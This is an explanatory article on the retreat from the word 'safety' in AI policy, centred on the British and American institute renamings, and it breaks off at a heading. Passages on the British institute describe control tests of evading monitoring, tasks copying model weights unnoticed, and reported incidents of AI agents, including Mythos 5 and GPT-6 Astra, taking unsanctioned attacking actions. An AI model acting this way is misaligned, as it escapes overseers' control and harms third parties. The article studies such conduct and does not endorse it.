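# The retreat from the word "safety" in AI research funding and policy

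## What "AI safety" named, and the words that replaced it

AI safety is the field concerned with preventing harm from artificial intelligence systems. In 2023 and 2024 several governments founded institutes with the phrase in their names, and over the next two years some of them dropped it. The British AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June. The international network that both belong to dropped "safety" from its name in December 2025. Some research funders and AI companies have made similar changes.

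A new name alone does not show what happened to an institute's research. Staff may keep the same projects, lose some immediately, or move to different ones over a few years. A new name also tends to coincide with a new minister, budget or set of priorities, any of which could change the research on its own. Working out what changed and why requires knowing what "safety" covered, and people in the field never agreed on that.

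### Broad and narrow safety

In *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini start from the simplest definition, that a project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from developing and deploying AI systems. This broad definition covers accidents, such as a medical system giving wrong advice; misuse, such as a criminal using a model to write malicious code; and loss of control, in which a system acts against its developers' or users' intentions in ways they cannot correct. It also covers social harms: bias, invasion of privacy, and misinformation.

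Harding and Kirk-Giannini think many safety researchers would accept this definition if asked, but complain that these researchers often don't act on it. People in the field tend to use the narrow sense, describing the field's goal as preventing catastrophes from future systems and treating work on bias or privacy as marginal. The definitions the two philosophers collect also differ. An influential 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues concerns "unintended and harmful behavior", and a definition from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology also refers to unintended behaviour. Read strictly, both leave out misuse, where a criminal gets the behaviour he wanted, while Wikipedia's definition includes both misuse and accidents.

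Some of the confusion over the term "AI safety" comes from its history. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) says the field took shape from the mid-2000s around the worry that hypothetical machines with general intelligence might harm humanity through their own flaws. As ordinary AI products spread, some researchers extended the term to cover them too. The online essay *Alignment and safety part one* describes a period when people spoke of "short-term" and "long-term" safety, and "short-term" covered both fairness research and preventing self-driving car crashes, which have almost nothing in common.

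Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out that a discipline's boundaries affect who collaborates with whom, who counts as an expert, and whose concerns reach political discussions, and that these effects grow once journals and funding bodies adopt those boundaries.

### Security, and a language that does not separate it

Security is the replacement word closest in meaning to safety. Lin and colleagues distinguish the two by intent, with safety covering unintended harm and security covering deliberate attacks. In their example from computer networks, Alice wants a message *m* to reach Bob intact, so she sends it with a checksum, CRC(*m*), a short number computed from the message. If noise on the line garbles the text, Bob's own calculation gives a different number, which reveals the error. But an adversary, Eve, can alter the message and compute a new checksum to match. To let Bob detect Eve's changes,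 Alice needs a message authentication code, MAC(*m*, *k*), which depends on a secret key *k* that Eve does not have.

Applied to AI, this rule classifies bias, misaligned objectives, failures in unfamiliar conditions and possible threats to human existence as safety problems. Poisoned training data, stolen models and prompt injection (instructions written to make a model ignore its safeguards) are security problems. Misuse can be either. A patient relying on a chatbot's mistaken medical advice counts as a safety problem, while an attacker tricking the same chatbot into producing malware counts as a security problem.

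Governments use "security" more loosely than Lin and colleagues, whose formal definition requires an attack on a model's data, algorithms or operations. Someone who asks an unguarded model for help with a chemical weapon hasn't attacked any of these, but officials still count the case as security because they also mean the security of the country. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* uses both meanings. It says the renamed American centre will help improve the security of AI systems and evaluate capabilities that may threaten national security.

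Loss of control is hard to classify. No human attacker intends it, so the rule of intent assigns it to safety, but Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, count it as security by treating the AI itself as the attacker. They asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and research to rank priorities for the field. Threat modelling for cases in which an AI system attacks the infrastructure that hosts it ranked fifth among the most cost-effective priorities. Several of the researchers disclose that they work for companies that sell AI security services, which gives them a commercial reason to favour a wide definition. The British government, with less commercial interest, took a similar line when Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, kept research into how AI might undermine human control in the work of the renamed institute. Bias is harder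 to include in security. Lin and colleagues note that an attacker might exploit a model's predictable biases to spread disinformation, but that would give security staff more reason to care about the exploit than about the person a biased model turns down for a loan.

How natural the boundary between safety and security looks depends partly on the language. Chinese engineers have long used one word, *anquan* (安全), for both. *此安全非彼安全* (Zhao, 2026; the English version is titled "Not All *anquan* Is the Same") opens with the British renaming, which kept the initials AISI but replaced "safety" with "security". The usual Chinese translations of the old and new names are identical. Xingyu Zhao, of the cybersecurity school at Wuhan University, proposes keeping *anquan* for safety and using *anbao* (安保), a word familiar from the protection of people and buildings, for security.

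Zhao argues that the missing word has harmful practical consequences. Suppose the makers of a self-driving car claim that they have a mitigation for every hazard they identified. An attacker might get past the signature check on software updates and install code that alters the car's perception, a security threat that would defeat the safety claim. If the review documents call everything an *anquan* problem, the reviewers may recheck the list of hazards and never ask for evidence about the update signatures. The example is plausible but hypothetical, and Zhao has no measurements of how often real reviews fail this way.

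Zhao thinks Chinese researchers are aware of the difference but have no fixed place for it in titles, keywords and checklists, so they have to work it out from context each time. English speakers have the two words but, as Lin and colleagues complain, often use them interchangeably. The different engineering methods exist in any language, but a vocabulary makes some divisions easy to write into a form or a job description. Drawing on earlier work on classification systems, Zhao argues that these divisions, once written down, affect what an organisation notices and records.

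### Reliability, resilience, standards, innovation

A reliable system performs its function consistently. Zhao lists reliability with safety, security, availability, integrity and maintainability as properties that engineers group under "dependability". Reliability covers many accidents but not misuse, since a model that consistently helps a fraudster is still reliable. It also leaves out some accidents, such as Zhao's example of a vehicle perception system that has no hardware fault but still endangers people because its performance has limits.

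Resilience is the capacity to keep working, or recover, under stress. The word already appears in definitions of security. Lin and colleagues, for example, define AI security as a system's property of remaining "resilient against intentional attacks". Used alone, the word also covers recovery from accidents. But resilience keeps a system functioning, which makes matters worse if the system does harm while functioning well.

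"Standards" and "innovation" are a different kind of word, because neither refers to a harm. A standard is an agreed method or requirement, and committees can write one for nearly anything. Zhao's tables include standards for functional safety in cars and for protecting information from intruders. So a centre for standards could cover all of AI safety in the broad sense or almost none of it, depending on which standards its managers choose to work on. For the American centre, the Commerce Department chose voluntary standards, with evaluations that concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Innovation is a goal that safety work may serve, by making people willing to use a product, or obstruct, by delaying it.

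The table sets out what each word covers in its ordinary meaning, before anyone has written a detailed remit around it.

| Word | Accidents | Misuse | Loss of control | Social harms such as bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety, broad sense | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Safety, narrow sense | If catastrophic | If catastrophic | Yes | Rarely |
| Security | If an attacker causes them | Yes, when deliberate | Disputed | If an attacker exploits them |
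| Reliability | Most | No | Erratic behaviour only | Uneven performance only |
| Resilience | Recovery from them | Attacks on the system | Little | No |
| Standards | If a standard covers them | If a standard covers it | If a standard covers it | If a standard covers them |
| Innovation | No | No | No | No |

### From Bletchley to Delhi

The titles of the international AI summits show the word receding over about two years:

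- November 2023, Bletchley Park, England: the AI Safety Summit.
- May 2024, Seoul: the AI Seoul Summit.
- February 2025, Paris: the AI Action Summit.
- 2026, Delhi: a summit under the heading of "Impact".

The word "safety" had left the summit's title by Seoul, eight months before Donald Trump returned to office, though governments there still issued a statement of intent on cooperation in "AI Safety Science". The break was sharper in Paris. In *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*, Vance (2025), the US vice president, told delegates that he had come to discuss AI opportunity, not AI safety, which had been the title of an earlier conference. He also said that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. Most participants still used the vocabulary, and some 60 countries signed a declaration that Fox News quoted as calling for AI that is "ethical, safe, secure and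 trustworthy". PBS's *Vance rails against excessive regulation at Paris AI summit* reported that the United States and Britain did not sign.

In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) compare the summit titles with the British and American renamings. They argue that each change had its own cause, but that all of them moved away from treating pre-release checks for catastrophic risk as the main public concern.

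The international network of AI safety institutes dropped "safety" from its name about a year after its launch. Nine countries and the European Union launched it in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. In its mission statement, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) set out to "advance AI safety" and minimise harm through joint research, testing, guidance and the inclusion of countries at every level of development. At a meeting in San Diego in early December 2025, the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's announcement of 9 December, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, attributes the change to the network's "evolving priorities" and the pace of the technology. Those reasons are consistent with a renewed interest in measurement, but they don't explain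 why the members removed "safety", since they were already testing models under the old name.

The network's membership did not change, but its language changed a good deal. Apart from the old title, the 2025 notice does not use the words "safety", "risk" or "harm", and refers instead to trust and adoption. It is harder to tell whether the work changed. The British AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the network's first guidance document, which covers how to choose benchmarks, keep evaluations comparable and draw out a model's full abilities. These topics fall within the testing and guidance promised in 2024, and an evaluator could apply the guidance to either dangerous or commercial capabilities. Canada and Singapore, two of the members that contributed essays, did so through bodies that still have "Safety" in their names.

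### The case against the word

American officials connected safety with regulation. In his Paris speech, Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. He also said that when "a massive incumbent" requests safety rules, governments should ask whether the rules would serve the public or the incumbent. Richards (2025), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, welcomed the speech as a "much-needed paradigm shift" away from treating AI as inherently a safety issue.

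The next charge was censorship. Online platforms often call their content moderation departments "trust and safety", so the word already had a political history when it came into use in AI. In the same speech, Vance turned from AI to European rules on misinformation and to image generators that had drawn George Washington as black, and he promised that American AI would stay free of ideological bias. The think tank R Street's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* combined the two complaints, describing the regulation he rejected as both risk-averse and "speech-limiting". Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, also combined them when he renamed the American institute, saying that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". Oddly, he attached the charge to "national security", a phrase that the renamed centre still uses.

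The British explanation was milder. Three days after Vance spoke, Kyle said in *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference* that the institute's scientists "are not looking into freedom of speech" or deciding what counts as bias or discrimination.

Another complaint is that safety means speculation. The American preference for "demonstrable" risks suggests this view. Kyle rejected "the doomsayers" and dwelt on fraud and hacking that were already happening, but he also said that losing control of advanced AI would be catastrophic. Some people who want much stricter rules than Vance does make a version of the same complaint. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, accuse AI companies and safety organisations of using "existential" risk and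 a supposed arms race with China to hurry AI into military use under weaker safeguards. Vance thinks talk of safety slows AI down, while Khlaaf and Myers West think it speeds AI up, though they probably have different speakers in mind.

Critics within the field add that the word was too vague. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of the Columbia Convening, describes a "multitude of definitions" that vary by context and community. Khlaaf and Myers West point to a firmer definition from safety engineering, in which a regulator judges a system against a level of risk that society has accepted. The nuclear engineer Chauncey Starr proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about 10⁻⁴ deaths per person per year, or 100 deaths a year in a population of one million. AI safety has no agreed number of this kind, so when a company calls a model safe, no one can say what would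 prove the claim wrong.

This seems the strongest of the objections, but it is a poor argument for the renamings, because "innovation" is no more precise than "safety". Several writers would instead keep the word and define it. Khlaaf and Myers West want to return "safety" to its engineering meaning, Lin and colleagues want to limit it to unintended harm, and Harding and Kirk-Giannini want everyone to use it in the broad sense. The online discussion *The goal of alignment is that the AI does not kill everyone* includes a proposal to use "AI safety" for harm in general and "AI existential safety" for existential risk.

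### Relabelling, narrowing and drift

Three terms describe what can follow a change of name. Relabelling leaves the work unchanged. Narrowing immediately removes some subjects from a body's remit, the official statement of what the body is meant to do. Drift is a gradual shift in research or hiring as people adapt to the incentives the new name creates, even if the remit still permits everything it did before.

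To detect narrowing, one compares remits and project lists from just before and just after the change and looks for a subject that has vanished. That comparison will miss drift, which takes several rounds of grants or hiring to appear. Detecting drift also requires a comparison with a similar organisation that kept its old name, because the whole field may be changing for other reasons. The change was relabelling if projects, staff and the division of money among subjects stay the same through both tests. Nobody can establish that in the first month, because the test for drift takes longer.

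A team that works on interpretability, the study of what happens inside an AI model and why it gives a particular output, might apply to a security programme by describing its method as a way to find hidden backdoors. The team has only relabelled its work if it then runs the experiments it had already planned, but its research has drifted if it studies nothing but backdoors by the third application, even though no official told it to drop anything.

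The answer also depends on where the comparison starts. Kyle (2025), in *Letter AI Security Institute*, told the chair of a parliamentary committee that the new British name "better reflects" what the institute was already doing, in effect calling the change a relabelling. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) counts the same event as a removal of civil society's concerns from the institute's scope, but it also describes a mandate that had begun moving towards national security before the new name formalised the shift. Both accounts could be right if the institute dropped these subjects before it changed its name. The loss of bias research counts as narrowing under the broad sense of safety, but someone who starts from the narrow sense may say that nothing was lost, because bias never belonged to AI safety.

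The effects of a new name are harder to separate from those of money and leadership. If a budget cut, a new director and a new title arrive in the same month, even a careful before-and-after comparison cannot show which of them ended a project. Cases in which either the word or the money changed, but not both, are more informative.

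## Britain: from AI Safety Institute to AI Security Institute

The British institute comes closest to having changed only its name. It kept its chair and chief scientist when Peter Kyle renamed it in February 2025, and nothing in its later descriptions of itself suggests a cut in staff or funding. Its founding documents are also detailed enough to compare with the later ones.

### The remit in 2023

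Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced the institute in October 2023. According to Computer Weekly, he said it would explore "all the risks, from social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme. The UK government's launch announcement, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, gave the same range, with humanity's complete loss of control over AI as the most extreme risk.

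The founding policy paper, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), has a box headed "Evaluation priorities" with four entries:

- Dual-use capabilities: how far a model could help someone with hacking, chemical or biological science, or large disinformation campaigns.
- Societal impacts: psychological harm, loss of privacy, manipulation, damage to democracy, biased outputs and systemic discrimination.
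- System safety and security: whether a model's safeguards hold up under attack.
- Loss of control: whether a model can deceive its operators, copy itself, or adapt to human attempts to stop it.

The paper also proposed tools for finding bias in training data, and it put both safety and security within the institute's scope. Security was therefore part of its work from the beginning, which gives some support to what ministers said later.

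The UK government's *AI Safety Summit introduction*, from the same period, also helps the government's case. It said existing international and domestic processes were the best place to deal with misinformation, bias and discrimination. But that decision was about the summit's agenda, and the government still included all three subjects in the institute's plans.

### "The work won't change"

In the UK government's press release on the renaming, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* (14 February 2025), Kyle promised that the institute's work "won't change". The release also said that the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech" and announced a new team on criminal misuse of AI. Ian Hogarth, the chair, added that the focus had been on security from the start.

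Ten days later, Kyle (2025) said in *AI Security Institute*, a written statement to Parliament, that the new name better reflected the priorities that staff had "always focussed on". He said their work "doesn't centre on" freedom of speech or deciding what counts as bias. A spokesperson for his department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, went further in UKTN's *AI Safety Institute rebrand is a ‘downgrade’ of ethics standards*, saying that the two subjects "have never been priorities for the Institute".

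Taken literally, Kyle's "won't change" was false, because the same press release announced a new team. He presumably meant that existing projects would continue. But the institute could drop bias and continue all its existing projects only if nobody there was working on bias.

"Doesn't centre on" is the easiest of these claims to defend, because it would be true even of an institute that spent a tenth of its effort on bias. "Never been priorities" is the hardest, because the founding paper lists biased outputs and discrimination under the heading "Evaluation priorities". The department could answer that this was a plan and that little came of it. The AI Security Institute's index of its own posts offers some evidence for that. None of the entries from before the renaming mentions bias in its title or summary, while several concern safeguards or tests of new models.

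However, an index of summaries can easily miss work described inside a longer post. Meyer (2025), in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, reported for Fortune that the institute had addressed the risk of AI reinforcing social biases in transport and emergency services, and had invited grant applications on such subjects. It seems most likely that bias was an official priority on which the institute published little, and that ministers then removed it. If so, the renaming narrowed the institute's remit but left most of its staff doing the same work under a new name.

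Adam Beaumont, who became the institute's director during 2025, later wrote in *Our 2025 year in review* that it had "shifted to a clearer, more focused remit, reflected in our new name" (Beaumont, 2025). He welcomed the shift, so he had no reason to invent a loss of scope. His account is hard to reconcile with Kyle's, unless the shift only meant dropping subjects that staff had barely touched.

### Where ministers sent bias

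Kyle (2025) told the chair of the Commons science committee in a letter that other parts of his department were dealing with bias and freedom of speech. He named two programmes: the department's work on AI assurance, which is meant to help the economy adopt AI safely and responsibly, and the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which backs "socio-technical" ways of tackling biased or discriminatory AI.

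Neither programme, as Kyle described it, replaces the founding paper's commitment to evaluate the most advanced models for biased outputs before and after release. The institute can do this testing because companies give it early access to their models. A competition for new ideas about fairness might produce a good method, but the winners would still need a model to test it on. Kyle did not mention freedom of speech in describing either programme.

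In July 2026 the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, broke up the department. According to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*, the institute moved to the Cabinet Office, at the centre of government, and responsibility for online safety and misinformation went to the culture department. The fact sheet lists no new department for the Fairness Innovation Challenge or the assurance work. They may well continue, because the government said it would redistribute all the old department's functions, but it is harder than it was in 2025 to tell which minister is responsible for bias in AI.

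### The research after the renaming

A month after the announcement, the AI Security Institute's *How we’re addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations* set out technical work on misuse and on developers losing control of highly intelligent systems. Meyer had concluded on the day of the announcement that the institute no longer appeared to be focusing on AI running out of control. That was wrong, though it was a fair reading of the press release, which doesn't mention the subject.

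The AI Security Institute sets out its new remit most fully in *Our Research Agenda*, which techUK's *The UK's AI Security Institute's Research Agenda* (2025) dates to 6 May. The agenda lists six areas of risk: cyber misuse, dual-use science, criminal misuse, autonomous systems, societal resilience and human influence. Bias and discrimination are not among them. Other teams work on measurement methods and on three kinds of solution: safeguards, control and alignment.

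Almost anyone would call much of this safety research. The autonomous systems team had built 50 tasks to test whether a model could replicate itself across the internet. In one, the model has to do a legitimate job while copying out a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) without a second AI noticing. The control team assumes that a model may be working against its developers and tests whether monitoring and restrictions would stop it. To make the tests realistic, the researchers imitate the codebases and infrastructure of leading AI companies.

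The alignment team's work is the furthest from any ordinary meaning of security. Its first aim is to make AI systems honest even if they become far more capable than people. The team looks for what it calls asymptotic guarantees, which are proofs that if a training process has converged, a stated claim about the resulting system is true. It then needs separate evidence that real training converges. One candidate method is debate, in which AI systems argue opposing sides and a judge decides. A known obstacle is that a dishonest debater can produce, in polynomial time, an argument that an honest one would need exponential time to refute. This problem involves no attacker, so it counts as safety under Lin and colleagues' rule of intent. The team's summary, in the AI Security Institute's *UK AISI's Alignment Team*, refers to risks to "safety and security".

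The table compares the founding plans and early work with the record since February 2025.

| Line of work | Before the renaming | Since the renaming | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Founding priority | Tests of self-replication, sabotage and monitoring | Grew |
| Alignment | Part of general research on safer systems | Its own team and agenda, plus external grants | Grew |
| Safeguards | Founding priority | Attacks on safeguards, studies of data poisoning | Continued |
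| Cyber misuse | Founding priority | Over 80 automated tests by May 2025, then simulated attacks on whole networks | Grew |
| Chemical and biological misuse | Founding priority | Tests continue, with much of the detail secret | Continued |
| Persuasion and misinformation | Split between misuse and societal impacts | Human influence team | Continued |
| Crime other than hacking | Little mention | Team with the Home Office on fraud and child abuse images | New |
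| Defence | Not in the founding priorities | Partnership with the defence ministry's laboratory | Partly new |
| Other societal impacts | Founding priority | Societal resilience team | New name, different subjects |
| Bias and discrimination | Founding priority | Not in the list of risks | Ended as a stated subject |

The institute's partnership with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory may have been less new than it looked. The press release describes it as future work, but Kyle wrote in his letter that the institute would "continue" to work with partners across government and that its scientists already collaborated closely with the laboratory.

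Of the research areas the institute kept, societal impacts changed the most. The research agenda describes societal resilience as a new activity for 2025, although the effects of AI on society had made up a quarter of the evaluation priorities in the founding paper. In July 2025 the AI Security Institute's *Navigating the uncharted* listed four subjects for the new team: overreliance on AI in critical systems, emotional dependence on chatbots, fraud and crime, and instability in financial markets. The work on emotional dependence continues the earlier interest in psychological harm. None of the four subjects continues the earlier interest in discrimination, although the team also said it wanted to monitor AI in healthcare, education and justice, where a biased system could do a lot of damage.

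The team has published little under its own name. The AI Security Institute's page for societal resilience has two posts, both from July 2025, one about crime. Related work has appeared under other headings, including a 2026 pilot study of how much AI raises productivity at work.

Research on misinformation fared much better than research on bias, though Sunak had mentioned the two together. In September 2025 the human influence team published a study of whether chatbots inform or misinform voters. In December it published an experiment on AI persuasion in *Science*, with more than 76,000 participants. The team existed before the renaming, and none of Kyle's statements excluded its subject.

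### Signs of drift

Drift is gradual, so the research agenda of May 2025 came too early to show it. The index of posts runs to October 2026, and hacking takes up much more of it than before. About a dozen of the 2026 posts concern cyber attacks or defence, judging by their titles and summaries. Only one post from before the renaming was mainly about hacking.

The AI Security Institute would probably have published more on hacking even if it had kept "safety" in its name, because AI models were getting much better at it. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, found that models had begun to complete hacking tasks that normally require ten years' experience, whereas in 2023 they had managed only apprentice-level tasks. In 2026 two models completed one of the institute's simulated attacks from start to finish.

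The institute's work on loss of control also grew, which is evidence against drift. About as many of the 2026 posts concern models that cheat, sabotage research, escape their test environments or otherwise act against instructions. Some posts belong in both groups. During a routine cyber test in 2026, the institute found that AI agents had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. Its follow-up examined why one model, Mythos 5, had pursued a supply-chain attack, which targets a victim through software or suppliers it relies on. It is hard to say whether that incident was a matter of safety or security.

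### Money, staff and leadership

The AI Safety Institute had two dozen researchers in February 2024 and a technical team of more than 30 by May (AI Safety Institute, 2024). By mid-2026, the renamed AI Security Institute reported more than 100 technical staff and funding of £66 million a financial year. None of these staff figures dates from the month of the renaming, so some of the growth may have come before it.

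In October 2026, the Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported that the budget would give the institute an additional £120 million. This is nearly two years of its existing funding, though the annual increase depends on how long the government takes to spend it.

Hogarth and the chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, joined the institute before it was renamed and were still there in mid-2026. Beaumont came from GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, where he had been chief AI officer. A director with that background might have moved the institute towards national security even without the new name. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced that Leung, who had helped to build the institute's research programme, would step down as chief technology officer that September. By late November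 the institute had two directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell. These changes in leadership will make it difficult to attribute any change in the research in 2027 to the renaming.

### Three objections

Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body that studies AI and society, objected to the government's AI institute dropping its focus on bias. In The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, he said that a "pared back approach" could leave "a whole range of harms" unaddressed, including some the government had promised to tackle through its institute. He said it was unclear whether any plan for these harms remained. He also pointed to scandals over biased AI in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain, and warned that inaction could turn the public against the technology.

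The department replied that it was still committed to tackling bias by supporting "market innovation and regulators", and Kyle's letter then named the two programmes. Birtwistle was right about the remit, since bias has not returned to the institute's list of risks. His phrase "a whole range of harms" was too broad, because the institute later studied emotional dependence, fraud and misinformation. The two programmes partly answered his point about a plan, but the department that ran them no longer exists.

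Andrew Dudfield, head of AI at the fact-checking charity Full Fact, called the renaming "another disappointing downgrade of ethical considerations". He argued that security and transparency support each other, and that if the government stopped examining what data goes into models, it would leave those choices to the largest internet platforms. The department replied that bias and free speech had never been priorities, but did not address transparency or training data.

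The institute later studied training data. In October 2025 it published work with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute suggesting that data poisoning may be easier than researchers had believed. A year later it tested whether filtering the training data of biological models makes them safer. Both studies were about whether data can make a model dangerous, but Dudfield seems to have been worried about who chooses the data and whether the public can see the choice. The institute does not appear to have published anything on either question.

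The institute's record on openness is mixed. The founding paper promised to make its work "available to the world", with exceptions for security. In Munich, Kyle said the government could not discuss its model test results publicly but would share them with allies. The research agenda leaves out the details of dual-use science. Yet in 2026 the institute published evaluations of named models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K3, and disclosed the incident in its own testing.

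AI Now's criticism concerned military and intelligence uses of advanced models much more than bias. Heidy Khlaaf, its chief AI scientist, took the defence partnership as a sign that the government was turning its attention to these uses. Khlaaf welcomed the possibility that the institute might investigate the risks, since the models have security weaknesses and an adversary may be able to extract sensitive data from them. But Khlaaf warned that "piecemeal or superficial scrutiny" could give the systems "a clean chit" before they were ready, and wanted people insulated from industry partnerships to evaluate them to the standard of safety-critical engineering.

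The government came closest to answering the objection in the institute's founding paper, which was published before the objection was raised. According to that paper, the institute would not declare any system "safe" and would take no responsibility for decisions to release one. Kyle plainly disagreed with Khlaaf about independence from industry. In his written statement, he described the institute's work as rooted in its partnerships with companies. The institute has since added or deepened agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and others. It has still published unwelcome findings, such as that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models. But none of its public posts is an evaluation of a military system, so outsiders cannot check whether Khlaaf's main fear was justified.

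In a later parliamentary exchange, included in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, the MP Anneliese Dodds said that the institute's pre-release analysis of models had not stopped the chatbot Grok from producing over three million sexualised images. She asked whether the voluntary approach to testing needed review. This is a serious criticism of British policy, but it would apply equally to the institute of 2023, which was never a regulator.

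### How much the name explains

The institute's work on alignment grew and its work on bias disappeared, as ministers had indicated, and they could have given the same instructions to an AI Safety Institute. If the word "security" had decided the remit, alignment should have been at risk of being cut, because it involves no human attacker, while bias might have kept a small place as a weakness for attackers to exploit.

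The new name and the new remit may also have had a common cause. A Conservative government wrote the founding paper, and a Labour government issued the new remit. Meyer thought the revised mission was part of a British strategy of aligning with the Trump administration, which was hostile both to talk of safety and to work on bias. If so, the new name reflected a decision that ministers had made for other reasons.

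Officials have continued to use the word "safety". The research agenda describes the institute as the largest government team in the world working on "AI safety and security research", and its 2026 joint statement with Germany also pairs the two words. In a speech that October, Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, called the safety of the British public his "non-negotiable priority" (Narayan, 2026, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*). The AI Security Institute's current mission statement uses neither "safety" nor "security" and refers instead to "the risks posed by advanced AI".

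The institute kept its money and most of its senior scientists but lost one stated subject, which was removed by a separate sentence in a press release rather than by the new name. Slower effects of the renaming can't be ruled out, because no comparable institute kept the old name under the same ministers and with the same budget. But the case suggests that when a renamed body loses far more than this, the cause is more likely to be its funding and instructions than its title.

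## The United States: two renamings of one federal centre

The American institute has changed its name twice. In June 2025 it received a new title and a new list of duties. In autumn 2026 it received another title but kept nearly the same duties. The American institute is therefore a better test than the British one of what a name does by itself, although its record is messier. In 2026 it also lost two directors within four months, and White House officials reportedly told it to stop publishing its findings.

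### The institute under its first name

The US AI Safety Institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. In its announcement, NIST (2023) said the institute would help evaluate AI "capabilities, limitations, risks and impacts", build testbeds, and share methods with allied countries. NIST (2024) later described the institute's task as advancing "the science of AI safety" and developing tests and guidelines that would speed up safe innovation. Innovation was therefore part of the institute's official purpose at least nine months before the word appeared in its name.

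In August 2024 the institute announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. According to THE Journal's *NIST's U.S. AI Safety Institute to Collaborate with Anthropic and OpenAI* (2024), the agreements gave the institute access to the companies' new models before and after public release.

Neither of NIST's descriptions mentions bias, but the cooperative research and development agreement that outside scientists signed to work with the institute did. NIST rewrote that agreement in March 2025. Citing a report in Wired, Smith (2025) wrote in *AI Bias is Not Ideological. It's Science* that NIST had removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of partners. NIST had encouraged partners in the earlier version to look for bias and discrimination in what models produce, but in the new one it told them to prioritise "reducing ideological bias, to enable human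 flourishing and economic competitiveness".

The phrase "ideological bias" echoes an executive order from that January, which called for AI free of "engineered social agendas", so it refers to political slant, a different problem from the one in the old agreement. Smith, who directs a responsible-AI programme at Berkeley, uses "bias" to mean that a system works worse for some people than for others. In a study of ChatGPT and ten varieties of English, Smith and five colleagues found that its replies to speakers of varieties other than standard American and British English showed 9% lower comprehension and were 25% worse for demeaning content. A partner could easily have proposed that study under the old agreement. It would be harder to justify under the new one, though Smith doesn't identify a project that the change stopped. In April, Whitford (2025) reported in *Trump's US AI priorities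 highlight messy interplay of science, politics* that the directive had begun to reach government scientists and their partners.

The administration removed the word "safety" from the partners' contract before removing it from the institute's name.

Its staff were in danger even earlier. In February 2025, Axios' *How AI safety is dying in government* (2025) reported that the administration was targeting the institute in its mass firings of probationary employees, who are usually recent hires. Most of the institute's staff were probationary because it was so new. Fortune (2025) pointed out that gutting it would seem inconsistent with what Howard Lutnick, the future commerce secretary, had said at his confirmation hearing three weeks before, when he praised NIST's scientists and their AI work in particular. The institute narrowly escaped major cuts.

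That May, officials were considering a name that kept the word "safety". Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* cited two people familiar with the plan, one of whom had seen an early draft of the press release. The draft gave the renamed body "largely the same responsibilities" as before.

### The duties of June 2025

On 3 June 2025, Lutnick announced the centre's new name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which dropped the word "Safety". The U.S. Department of Commerce described it as industry's main point of contact in government for research on "harnessing and securing" commercial AI, and listed six duties. The centre would write security guidelines and help companies develop voluntary standards. It would also sign voluntary agreements with developers and test models for national security risks. It would compare American systems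 with those of adversaries, and check the adversaries' systems for backdoors. Finally, it would work with defence and intelligence agencies on evaluation methods, and represent American interests abroad.

The old phrase "risks and impacts" was open-ended. Under it, the institute of 2023 could have studied a hiring model that turns down qualified women, but none of the six duties of 2025 covers that. The change narrowed the institute's scope, removing roughly what the British institute lost.

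In 2023 NIST wanted to align tests and benchmarks with allies. The centre's 2025 duties are instead to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments" and ensure American "dominance" of international standards. Work on adversaries' systems was added, at least on paper.

British ministers explicitly kept loss of control, but the American centre's duties don't name it. The centre must concentrate on "demonstrable" risks, and although the words "such as" leave room for risks that aren't listed, a sceptic would call the risk of a model turning against its own developers undemonstrated. The closest listed duty, on "covert, malicious behavior", applies only to adversaries' systems. A team looking for hidden behaviour in an American model therefore has to argue that its work falls within the remit, which it wouldn't have to do for a Chinese model.

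These changes are hard to reconcile with the draft that Axios described in May. Officials may have rewritten the duties in the final weeks before the announcement. Or the draft may already have contained something like the final list, and Axios's source, thinking mainly of testing and company agreements, saw little difference. If the second explanation is right, officials nearly announced the same narrower duties under a name that included "Safety".

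### "Super Intelligence"

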